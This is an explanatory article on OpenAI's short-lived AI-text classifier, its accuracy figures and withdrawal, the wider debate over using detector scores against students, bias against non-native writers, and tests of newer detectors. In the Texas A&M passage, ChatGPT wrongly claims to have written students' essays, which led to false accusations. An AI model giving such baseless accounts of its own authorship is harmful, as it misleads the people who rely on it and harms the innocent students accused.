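# OpenAI's withdrawal of its AI-written-text classifier in July 2023

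## What OpenAI released in January 2023 and how it withdrew it in July

The AI Text Classifier was a free web tool that OpenAI ran from 31 January to 20 July 2023. A user pasted in a passage of at least 1,000 characters, and the tool gave it one of five labels, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated. Other companies and researchers were building similar programs, usually called detectors, which estimate from the wording alone whether AI wrote a text. OpenAI's tool drew particular attention because the company also made ChatGPT, the chatbot that schools were worried about. OpenAI said it withdrew the tool because of its "low rate of accuracy".

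ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. By the time American schools opened for the new year, New York City, Los Angeles and other big districts had begun to block it, according to O'Brien and Gecker (2023), in *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*. Seattle blocked it in December and then restored access for teachers. At least some schools were already planning around OpenAI's detection service on the day it appeared. A technology specialist in a Maryland district told O'Brien and Gecker that districts like that one would probably unblock ChatGPT eventually, especially once the service was in place.

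OpenAI had released an earlier detector in 2019 for the output of GPT-2, a much weaker ancestor of ChatGPT. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested it alongside other open-source detectors in *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023).

### How the classifier worked

OpenAI's launch announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), describes the classifier as a fine-tuned language model, meaning that OpenAI trained a general language model further on one narrow task. The training data consisted of pairs of passages on the same topic, one written by a person and one by an AI. To make the pairs, OpenAI collected text that it believed people had written, split each piece into a prompt and a response, and had various language models write their own responses to the prompts.

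Because the topics matched, the classifier had mostly the manner of writing to learn from. If the human half had been mostly encyclopedia articles and the AI half mostly chatty answers, it could have scored well just by telling encyclopedias from chat. TechCrunch's *OpenAI releases tool to detect AI-generated text, including from ChatGPT* adds that the AI half came from 34 systems built by five organisations. The human half came from Wikipedia, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and sample answers that people had written for an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI conceded that some of this "human" text might have been AI output, since so much AI text was already on the web.

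Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, told O'Brien and Gecker, "We don't fundamentally know what kind of pattern [the classifier] pays attention to." A teacher who got a "likely AI-generated" result therefore could not identify what in the essay had produced it.

The classifier gave each text a score between 0 and 1. A detection tool flags texts that score above a set threshold, and raising that threshold means it wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text. OpenAI set a high threshold to protect human writers, and the classifier gave its top label only when its confidence was very high.

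OpenAI was frank about the classifier's limits in its announcement. It called the tool "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters (roughly 150 to 250 words), much worse in languages other than English, and unreliable on computer code. No such tool can tell who wrote very predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because it would be the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Users could also edit AI text to get it past the classifier. On writing very unlike its training data, the classifier was sometimes extremely confident and wrong. TechCrunch reported that it was also weak on writing by children, which was a problem because schools were waiting for such a tool.

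OpenAI therefore advised using the tool to complement other ways of finding out where a text came from, not as the main basis for a decision. Semafor's *ChatGPT's creator releases new tool to detect if something was written* quotes a similar line, that a result "should not be the sole piece of evidence". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models*, OpenAI had not yet evaluated the classifier on student essays or on texts that a person and an AI had written together. Most of the public discussion was about student essays.

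### What the published figures mean

OpenAI tested the classifier on what it called a challenge set, a harder collection of English texts. The classifier flagged 26% of the AI-written texts as AI-written (the true positive rate) and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written texts (the false positive rate). These rates count only the top label. The Decoder gives the shares for all five labels, and the last column of the table below divides the AI share by the human share.

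| Label | Score | AI-written texts | Human-written texts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very unlikely AI-generated | below 0.1 | 2% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Unlikely | 0.1 to 0.45 | 10% | 15% | 0.7 |
| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 34% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Possibly | 0.9 to 0.98 | 28% | 21% | 1.3 |
| Likely AI-generated | above 0.98 | 26% | 9% | 2.9 |

A label is evidence for AI authorship if its ratio is above 1 and evidence against it if the ratio is below 1. Even the top label was less than three times as common on AI texts as on human ones. "Possibly AI-generated" was hardly evidence at all. "Unlikely" and "unclear" had almost the same ratio, so a teacher could learn almost nothing from which of the two a text received.

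According to the table, if OpenAI had lowered the threshold to count "possibly" as a flag too, the true positive rate would have risen from 26% to 54% and the false positive rate from 9% to 30%.

The classifier's scores were not reliable as probabilities on the challenge set. TechCrunch explained "likely" as a chance of over 98% that AI wrote the text. With equal numbers of AI and human texts from that set, 26 of every 35 texts with this top label would be AI-written, or about 74%. OpenAI warned of this problem when it said that such classifiers are "poorly calibrated outside of their training data".

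The 26% figure, which TechCrunch called the tool's success rate, covers only AI-written texts. Overall accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI, that a tool classifies correctly, and an overall accuracy of 26% would be much worse than a coin flip. If "likely" counts as a flag and every other result as no flag, the classifier got 26% of the AI texts and 91% of the human texts right. That gives an overall accuracy of 58.5% on an even mix. On a set where one text in five is AI-written, it gives 78%, slightly below the 80% that a tool would score by never flagging anything.

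A measure that does not depend on the threshold is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a tool gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Decoder reports an AUC of 0.97 on OpenAI's validation set and 0.66 on the challenge set. (The five labels alone roughly reproduce the second number. Comparing every AI text with every human text, and counting ties as half, gives about 0.64.)

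The gap between the new classifier's 0.97 on the validation set and 0.66 on the challenge set is probably due to how validation sets are made. Developers usually take them from the same pool as the training data, so they contain the same kinds of writing by the same kinds of author. A good validation score shows that a classifier works on writing like its training data, but it is much weaker evidence that it works on writing from elsewhere. OpenAI's older detector had a larger gap, scoring 0.95 on the validation set and 0.43 on the challenge set. A score below 0.5 means that it more often ranked the human text as more likely to be AI-written. The new classifier's 0.66 was an improvement, though still closer to guessing than to a perfect score. Performance also fell as the language model that had written the text got larger.

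### What a flag was worth in a classroom

A teacher can't tell from the two error rates alone how likely it is that a flagged essay is AI-written. That likelihood also depends on the base rate, the share of all checked texts that are AI-written.

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays and AI wrote 200 of them. At a true positive rate of 26%, the top label catches 52 of the 200. At a false positive rate of 9%, it also lands on 72 of the 800 essays that students wrote themselves. That makes 124 flags, of which 72, or 58%, are wrong. Another 148 AI-written essays go through without a flag. The result shifts a lot with the base rate:

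| AI-written essays in 1,000 | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 26 | 81 | 76% |
| 200 | 52 | 72 | 58% |
| 500 | 130 | 45 | 26% |

If fewer than about 26% of students cheat, most flags fall on honest students. This threshold matches the classifier's true positive rate only by coincidence. A teacher does not know what share of students cheat, and a flag is least reliable in classes where few do.

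All this assumes that the challenge-set rates carry over to essays, which OpenAI had not checked. An independent test by Liu and colleagues shows how much the rates can vary. While the tool was still online, they tested it on abstracts of research papers, 300 human-written and 300 ChatGPT-written for each field. In computer science, it labelled 45.3% of the human-written abstracts "unclear", 3.7% "possibly" AI-generated, and none "likely" AI-generated. It labelled 30.7% of the abstracts that ChatGPT had written from a title "likely" AI-generated. In physics, it gave that label to 19.3% of the ChatGPT abstracts and none of the human ones. In the humanities and social sciences, it gave it to 12% of the ChatGPT abstracts and 0.7% of the human ones.

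On this material, a top-label flag was good evidence, and the 58% in the example above would be far too pessimistic. Zero errors in 300 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%, still far below 9%. The high threshold worked as OpenAI intended, but it meant the tool often gave no answer. Nearly half of the human computer-science authors got a verdict of "unclear", which does little to help someone under suspicion. The classifier also failed on subtler uses of AI. When Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT polish existing computer-science abstracts instead of writing new ones, none got the top label and 66% came back as "unclear".

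Research abstracts are a narrow and formal kind of prose, and all the AI text in this test came from one model, so the near-zero false positive rate does not replace OpenAI's 9% or show that the tool was safe for schools. The classifier's false positive rate depended on who was writing and in what form, and nobody had published a rate for school essays.

### The withdrawal

OpenAI took the classifier offline on 20 July 2023 and explained why in a two-sentence note at the top of the January announcement. It wrote that the tool was "no longer available due to its low rate of accuracy". The company said it was working to incorporate feedback and researching "more effective provenance techniques for text" (provenance is information about where content came from and how it was made or edited). It had also promised to build tools that would let people "understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated".

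The tool's web address now led to a "Page Not Found" message, Goodwin (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s AI Text Classifier no longer available*. News of the change took some days to spread. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) appeared on 26 July and described the update as "posted with little fanfare". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI removes tool that could detect when a text is written* (2023) came out the same day. Kelly wrote in CNN's *ChatGPT creator pulls AI detection tool due to ‘low rate of accuracy’* that OpenAI had quietly shut the tool down "last week".

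Both 26 July reports included a reaction from Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales. Walsh argued that if the company that builds the chatbot gives up on detecting its text, even with all its inside information, outsiders such as the plagiarism-software firm Turnitin probably have no hope. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from the classifier's failure. The classifier judged wording alone, and OpenAI had built it to recognise text from many companies' models, so its failure reveals little about what inside information could achieve, and it doesn't establish what later detectors can do.

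The note's promise about audio and visual content comes almost word for word from the fifth of eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Seven companies, including OpenAI, made the commitments, and the Biden administration announced them on 21 July, as Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. That is one day after the date in OpenAI's note. The dates need not conflict, since 20 July is when the tool became unavailable, and OpenAI may have written the note later or known that the announcement was coming.

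The commitment covers sound and images but not text. Some of the press missed this, including the German broadcaster DW, which reported in *AI* that the companies' watermarks would cover text too. The White House document also limits the commitment to models more powerful than any then on the market. OpenAI's note thus announced the end of a tool for text alongside a pledge about other media. For text, OpenAI offered research, with no date and no product, although Axios' *OpenAI releases tool to detect machine-written text* (2023) had reported in January that the company was looking at watermarks.

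The note gave no new error rates and did not describe the feedback OpenAI had requested from teachers, parents and students. OpenAI offered a partial explanation around September 2023, in guidance for educators. Its first answer to whether AI detectors work was "In short, no", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits that AI Writing Detectors Don't Work*. The current version, OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, has the softer "not in our experience". It also reports that when OpenAI tried to train a detector, the program labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated and showed signs of bias against people who had learned English as a second language. OpenAI gives no figures for these findings and does not say whether the program was the classifier it had released.

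When OpenAI released the classifier in January 2023, it published the tool's poor accuracy figures, listed the ways it would fail, and explained that it wanted to learn "whether imperfect tools like this one are useful". On that account, the withdrawal in July ended an honest experiment that had given a negative answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI discontinues its AI text detector due to lack of accuracy* is less charitable and questions why OpenAI released a tool it already knew was inaccurate. The article speculates that OpenAI may have wanted to show that detectors do not work, as a sort of anti-marketing, but it offers no evidence for that motive, and OpenAI's request for feedback is enough to explain the release.

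As far as the published figures go, the classifier was no less accurate in July than in January, so its "low rate of accuracy" does not explain why OpenAI withdrew it when it did. Teachers who had been using the tool had the most at stake, and they got no advance notice. A teacher who had relied on a "likely AI-generated" label in May could not run the essay again in August, and OpenAI's note gave no advice on what to do about earlier results.

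## The case against using detector scores on students

Other detectors stayed on the market after OpenAI withdrew its classifier, and teachers kept using them. Two of the best known were GPTZero and the detector that Turnitin had added to its plagiarism software in April 2023. Many academics think that nobody should use scores from such tools against a student. Some of their arguments depend on how often the tools are wrong, but the main one would apply even to a detector much more accurate than OpenAI's.

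### A number without a source

The main argument rests on a difference between copied text and AI text. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, looks back on a decade of building plagiarism-detection tools. If a student had copied a paragraph, a university could prove it at a hearing because the original existed and had a date. AI text has no original, and Goldbach writes that a detector produces a number but no explanation of why it flagged the text.

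Text matching also made mistakes, such as highlighting quotations that students had cited properly. But Undark's *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* points out that an instructor could look at the match and dismiss it. An AI score gives the instructor no matching text to check.

A detector score is hard for a student to dispute because it comes with no reasoning. An accused student can only offer separate evidence of having written the essay, such as drafts or a version history. In effect the student has to prove their innocence, and whether they can may depend on whether their word processor saved earlier versions.

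Even a small false positive rate produces many false flags across a university. When Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023, it estimated that the tool could have wrongly labelled around 750 of the 75,000 papers submitted in 2022, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). That is a false positive rate of 1%, far below the classifier's 9%. A more accurate detector would wrongly flag fewer students, but those students would still have no evidence to rebut.

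### Three accusations

In May 2023 Jared Mumm, who taught an animal science class at Texas A&M University–Commerce, emailed students that they were in danger of failing for using ChatGPT to cheat. According to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted, Mumm had pasted their essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. He gave a zero to students whose essays got a yes. One senior, who had attended the graduation ceremony days earlier, brought Mumm the time stamps from Google Docs.

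Texas A&M University-Commerce later said that no student had failed the class and that it had barred no one from graduating over the matter. Several students had cleared their names, one had admitted using ChatGPT, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment. The Post reported that this last group's diplomas were on hold until they finished the assignment.

Mumm had not used a detector. OpenAI now warns educators that ChatGPT's answers to questions like "did you write this?" are "random and have no basis in fact". The Post mentions OpenAI's classifier only as background, and nothing suggests that Mumm tried it. So the case is weak evidence about detectors, though it shows how much trust an instructor may put in an automated answer. The university responded in part by planning to adopt detection tools.

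A few months earlier, William Quarterman, a senior at the University of California, Davis, got a zero on a take-home history midterm, and his professor referred him to the judicial affairs office. The professor had found his answer too general and had run it through a real detector, according to Tech & Learning's *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI*. Mollenkamp (2023) identifies the tool as GPTZero in *How Does a Tool That Detects Cheating With ChatGPT Grapple*.

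Quarterman had written the essay in Google Docs, and its edit history showed him working on it over two or three hours. His family also showed that the detector flagged Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech and parts of Genesis. The university cleared him, and he graduated on time. Both his parents had legal training, and Quarterman doubted that an international or first-generation student without that support would have managed as well. Futurism reports that a second student at the university, Louise Stivers, went through the same process after a detector flagged her work.

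Mollenkamp also reports that academic-integrity watchdogs reply that a dropped charge means only that nobody proved misconduct. That is right in general, but in Quarterman's case the edit history is fairly good evidence of innocence. A student could still, in principle, type out a chatbot's answer slowly.

OpenAI's classifier came up at the university only as an argument against detectors. In *Student, faculty discuss the use of AI detectors at universities* (Gauer, 2023), the parent of an accused student said that OpenAI's detector had a false positive rate of 8%, slightly below the published figure. The parent said thousands of honest applicants could lose their places if universities screened every application essay.

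The best-documented case went to court. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from the university's support programme. Professor Micah Oelze gave it a zero and reported Newby for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied it and submitted results from two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, both showing a 0% chance of AI authorship.

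Adelphi's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Oelze then emailed Newby to say he had expected the office to make its own decision, and encouraged him to contest the finding. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, decided on 28 January 2026, New York judge Randy Sue Marber (2026) annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to expunge it from Newby's record. Marber held that Oelze's email undermined the charge. Adelphi had also broken its own rules by not letting Newby bring an adviser, ignoring his two detector results, and letting one person decide both the case and the appeal. Newsday reported that the family spent six figures on legal costs. OpenAI's classifier played no part, since it had been offline for over a year when Newby wrote the essay.

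The ruling was a clear win for the student, but it gives less support to the case against detectors. Marber did not decide whether Turnitin's detector is accurate or whether AI wrote the essay. One ground for the ruling was that Adelphi should have considered two more detector scores, which suggests that such scores have some value as evidence.

Vendors also say that a score should not stand alone. A Turnitin spokeswoman told Newsday that its detector is "one, but not the only, tool" for educators. This is sensible, but it would not have protected Quarterman or Newby, because both professors had a second reason. Quarterman's professor found the answer too general, and Oelze wrote that Newby's essay did not sound like Newby or any college student. Such impressions are not independent of the score. Plain, general prose can seem machine-like to a teacher, and a detector may score it highly for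 much the same reason, so the two together are weaker evidence than they seem. An edit history, or ten minutes of questions about the essay, is better evidence because it does not depend on style.

### Writers whom detectors flag more often

The best-known study of bias in detectors, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have written them. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of them as AI-generated (61.3% in the published version), compared with 5.2% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

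At least one of the seven detectors flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven agreed on 18. A suspicious teacher who tried one detector after another would therefore have found apparent evidence against nearly every writer. A teacher who acted only when all seven agreed would still have accused a fifth of them.

Liang and colleagues explain the result through perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict each word in a text from the words before it. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity, and many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. But people writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and use simpler grammar, which makes their wording predictable too. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

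To test this explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT change the word choices in both sets of essays and ran the detectors again.

| Essays | Average share flagged, original | Average share flagged, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TOEFL, reworded to sound more like a native speaker | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| US eighth-grade, simplified to sound like a non-native speaker | 5.2% | 56.7% |

The second row is weaker evidence because ChatGPT had reworded those essays, so a detector that flagged them was not entirely wrong. The first row does not have this problem, because the detectors were less likely to flag those essays after an AI had edited them. A student who wrote an essay without AI could therefore avoid a false accusation by having an AI edit it.

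Liang and colleagues did not include OpenAI's classifier among the seven detectors they tested in March 2023, although it was online at the time. The tool listed under OpenAI's name is the GPT-2 detector from 2019. They also tested GPTZero, but not Turnitin.

Liang and colleagues call their samples relatively small, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. With 91 essays, the margin of error on a rate of 61% is about ten points either way, and the gap to the American essays is 56 points. The more important limitations are that the essays came from one exam and one website, and that the two groups differed in age and task as well as native language.

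The age of the tools is a more serious objection. Most of the seven relied on GPT-2, and detectors have changed a lot since March 2023. According to Undark, Turnitin has since adjusted its detector to avoid flagging non-native writers more often than native ones, though the company acknowledges that the tool still makes mistakes. *A flag is not a verdict* describes a newer study in which the bias did not reappear. However, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, reports a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers across six experiments, against 3.2% for native speakers. The bias was probably real in the tools of 2023, but it is a poor guide to any particular product in 2026. Goldbach was still citing the 61% figure that November as evidence that detectors fail.

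The evidence on autistic writers is thinner. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested only OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector, on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from comparable general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, to rule out an effect of length, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

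The difference is statistically significant but small, at four or five extra flags per thousand posts. Chambers and Kelley could not confirm who was autistic, and they suspect this hid a larger gap. Predictable wording does not seem to be the cause, because the posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity. The study is not evidence about Newby's essay, which was a different kind of writing and was checked by a different detector.

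### Washington State's decision

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 and published its reasons. Vice Provost Bill Davis wrote in a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (2026), that the tool had checked 148,547 assessments in the autumn term of 2024. The memo attributes a false positive rate of 1–2% to Turnitin. At 1%, the tool would have wrongly flagged about 1,485 of those assessments.

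That calculation treats every assessment as human-written, which is surely wrong. If AI had written a fifth of them, the same rate would give about 1,190 false flags, and a 2% rate would give about 2,380. The memo's estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to the scale, but it is not a count of accused students.

According to the same memo, 33% of the AI-related cases before the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because a detector result was the only evidence. The students in these cases went through a hearing on evidence that the boards could not accept, although the finding does not prove that they were innocent.

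Instructors objected in a forum post to the university's faculty senate. WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* includes their complaint that the university had already banned cases based on a score alone, so the memo blamed the tool for a prohibited use. Some instructors had used a flag only as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier work. They also complained that the tool had disappeared mid-semester with very little warning, and asked what would replace it.

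The hearing figures support Davis on the first point. If a third of cases rested on a score alone, the existing rule was not stopping instructors from bringing them. The question about a replacement is harder to answer, because the memo tells instructors to redesign their assessments, but those who teach online courses built around writing said this was not always possible. They also cannot simply rely on their own judgement, since the memo notes that even human experts can have false positive rates of 4% or more. According to Goldbach, England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE found in November 2026 that students could use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little effort. Removing a detector protects honest students from its false positives, but it does not make those assessments harder to complete with AI.

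### How widely universities have dropped detectors

Davis's memo names six other American research universities that had banned the use of Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases, including Indiana, Michigan State and the University of Washington. Token Runner adds Yale, which has disabled the detector, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which decided not to offer one to its staff. In Canada, the University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* announced that the university would stop using the detector from September 2025. Waterloo staff had seen it score human writing as 100% AI-generated more than once. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, heard from nine South African universities. Some had stopped using detectors, and one had never used them.

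The headline of Digital Journal's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) suggests a general retreat from detectors by October 2026, but nobody seems to have published a full count, and many institutions were still paying for them in 2025. Undark found that the California State University system spent an extra $163,000 on Turnitin's AI detector that year. Schools have moved away from detectors less than research universities have. Broward County in Florida is spending more than $550,000 on a three-year Turnitin contract, according to Michigan Public (2025), and Chambers and Kelley cite a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers regularly used detectors.

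OpenAI's advice has supported the universities that stopped using detectors. In its September 2023 guidance, as quoted in ProPakistani's *AI Checking Tools Don’t Actually Work, Not Even ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI counted its own classifier among the tools that had not proved reliable. The current version is less consistent, because OpenAI says it cannot comment on the usefulness of other developers' detectors, then says a few lines later that detectors "cannot" accurately identify AI text. It also warns that students with a formulaic or concise style may be more likely to be falsely flagged. OpenAI has a commercial interest here, since on the same page it invites universities to become partners and says it expects their use of its products to grow.

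OpenAI suggests that teachers ask students to share their ChatGPT conversations and cite the tool as a source, instead of relying on detection. That could work well in a course that permits AI, but a student who cheats in a course that forbids it can say there was no conversation to share.

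## The case that better detectors can be trusted

People who defend detectors mostly agree that OpenAI's classifier was poor, but they see it as an early tool whose failure does not show that detection is impossible. Pangram, which sells a detector, argues in *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* that universities and the public gave up on detection as impossible, or even snake oil, while companies were greatly improving it. When the host of Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* asked whether detection works, Brian Jabarian, a University of Chicago economist who has tested several detectors, answered "Absolutely." He added that the tools differ a lot and that a web search will not find the best one.

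Another argument for detectors is fairness. A student who obeys a ban on AI competes for grades with students who ignore it. If nobody can tell their essays apart, the student loses marks by obeying, and a university that drops its detector does not help that student.

### Whether any detector can work

Some computer scientists doubted that better engineering would be enough to make detectors reliable. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and AI text. Human text and AI text can each be described by a probability distribution over possible texts. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text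 could come from both.

The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its true positive rate can never exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second as the threshold moves. The largest area that this rule allows gives the limit:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.5, the best possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If TV is 0.2, it is 0.68, close to the 0.66 that OpenAI's classifier scored on its challenge set. The rule behind the formula is more useful to a school: the share of AI texts a detector catches can't exceed its false positive rate plus TV. If the school accepts a false positive rate of 1%, even the best possible detector can catch at most 51% of AI texts when TV is 0.5, and at most 21% when TV is 0.2.

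The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it does not establish how far apart human and AI writing are. Sadasivan and colleagues expected the TV distance between them to shrink as language models improved. They gave some evidence from simulations and estimates, but acknowledged that TV is hard to estimate from a finite sample.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but apply it to many texts at once. Suppose a detector looks only for one phrase, which appears in 55% of AI texts and 45% of human ones. On a single text its AUC is 0.55, barely better than guessing. Over 100 texts from each source, the expected counts are 55 and 45, and the AI source has the higher count about 92% of the time. Unless the two distributions are identical, TV between collections of text approaches 1 as the collections grow. The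 amount of text needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts, so half the distance requires about four times as much text.

This reply assumes that all the samples come from the same source and, in its simplest form, that they are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a version for dependent text. Their motivating example, a social media account with a long history of posts, fits these assumptions well. A student essay fits them less well because it is short, its sentences depend on each other, and the student may have written only half of it. A teacher could pool a term's essays, but they would not all come from the same source if the student used AI for only one of them.

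The two results are compatible. Whether a detector can work on a single essay depends on how much human and AI writing differ at that length, which only testing can show.

### How a current detector learns

Pangram's founders describe their method in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), which uses the company's own figures. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. As OpenAI had done, they paired human texts with AI texts on the same subject. For a restaurant review, a language model would write another review of the same business, with the same star rating and about the same length.

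Adding more random pairs to the training data made little difference beyond about 40,000 examples of each kind of writing, and accuracy never got above 98%. Emi and Spero think that most pairs were too easy to teach the detector anything. They therefore used a technique called hard negative mining. They ran the partly trained detector over the pool of human documents and picked out ones that it wrongly flagged as AI-written. They had a language model write a matching text for each, added both to the training data and trained again, repeating the cycle until the detector stopped improving.

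The researchers report that the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on human documents they had kept out of training. They also report that the detector flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays that Liang and colleagues had used to show bias, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates learning English. If those figures are right, the bias of the 2023 tools is avoidable.

The training data pool held 15 million reviews but only 23,000 pieces of student writing, too few for the mining step. Emi and Spero write that performance on student writing did not change, but their table shows the false positive rate on student writing falling from 0.75% to 0.04%. They "strongly discourage" using the detector as the sole arbiter of academic integrity.

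### Independent tests

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran four detectors on 1,992 human passages and 1,992 passages from each of four language models. The human passages were news articles, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review, all from before 2020. The table gives the false positive and false negative rates with every detector's threshold set at 0.5.

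| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, by model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| Open-source detector trained on GPT-2 output | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

Jabarian and Imas also report results using a separate threshold for each detector and genre. With these thresholds, Originality.ai missed less than 5% of the AI passages in every genre. But they chose the thresholds using the same passages they tested on, so the results are probably better than a school would get.

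These numbers are far better than OpenAI's. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 200 of them AI-written, OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged 72 students. At Pangram's rates, the same school would catch about 195 of the 200 AI-written essays and probably wouldn't falsely accuse anyone. Pangram's AUC was about 0.998 or higher in every genre, which is possible under Sadasivan and colleagues' formula only if TV is at least 0.93. This means that whole passages by the models of mid-2025 were still statistically very different from human writing.

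This may not carry over to student essays, because the test contained none. Half of the human passages were excerpts from novels, mostly old ones, and another 300 were reviews. Books and reviews also make up about 22 million of the 28 million documents in Pangram's pool, so the test passages were probably closer to most of that pool than to student essays.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested newer versions in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), including 16 from fiction. When three leading language models wrote from a plain request, the detectors missed at most 2 of 297 passages, so the newer models had not become harder to detect by default. When the same models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai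 18%. All three missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing.

Rewording AI text also lowers detection, by amounts that vary widely between tests. Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through a commercial rewriting tool. GPTZero then missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts and found that they caught fewer than 4% of AI texts after rewording. A detector that resists one rewriting tool may not resist another. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race and want regular public audits, like stress tests for banks.

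People can also be good at detecting AI writing. In 2025 Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people to judge 300 articles, half of them AI-written, and to explain their decisions. The majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about only one article, which was AI-written, so none of the 150 human authors was wrongly accused. *Beyond Detection* (2026) notes that these readers considered clarity, originality and formality as well as typical AI vocabulary, and that rewording did not mislead them. Unlike detection software, they could give reasons that an accused student could dispute. But schools can't afford five careful readers per essay, and a single teacher who has little experience of writing with chatbots would probably do much worse.

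### What a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean

Best Writing's *11 AI Writing Detectors, Ranked by What Benchmarks Actually Show* gives Pangram's claimed false positive rate as 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* claims a lower rate of 1 in 25,000 for academic essays and cites Turnitin's own figure of 0.51%.

Washington State University counted 148,547 assessments in one term, according to its memo. If students had written all of them without AI, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 15 false flags, and a rate of 1 in 25,000 about 6. Turnitin's figure would produce about 760. A university could properly investigate 15 cases, with drafts and an interview for each, but could hardly do so for several hundred.

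The independent tests are too small to confirm a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. A detector that makes no errors on 1,992 human passages could still have a true rate of up to about 0.15%, which would mean some 220 false flags at Washington State. One that makes no errors on Epoch AI's 495 passages could have a rate of up to about 0.6%, or 900 false flags. To support the claim, a tester would need around 30,000 human-written student essays without a single false flag.

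Buyers have reason to ask for that evidence. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a proposed settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector as 98% accurate. According to the commission's complaint, independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The order barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. Workado's conduct is not evidence against Pangram or GPTZero, but it shows that buyers can't rely on an advertised accuracy figure alone.

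### Languages other than English

Most of the good results come from English. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested five free, English-trained detectors on Kazakh text, using human passages that were all online before ChatGPT came out. One flagged 81.4% of the human passages and only 52.2% of the AI passages from the main test set. Another flagged 79.6% of the student reports and essays. A third flagged none of the human text, but it didn't flag any of the AI text either.

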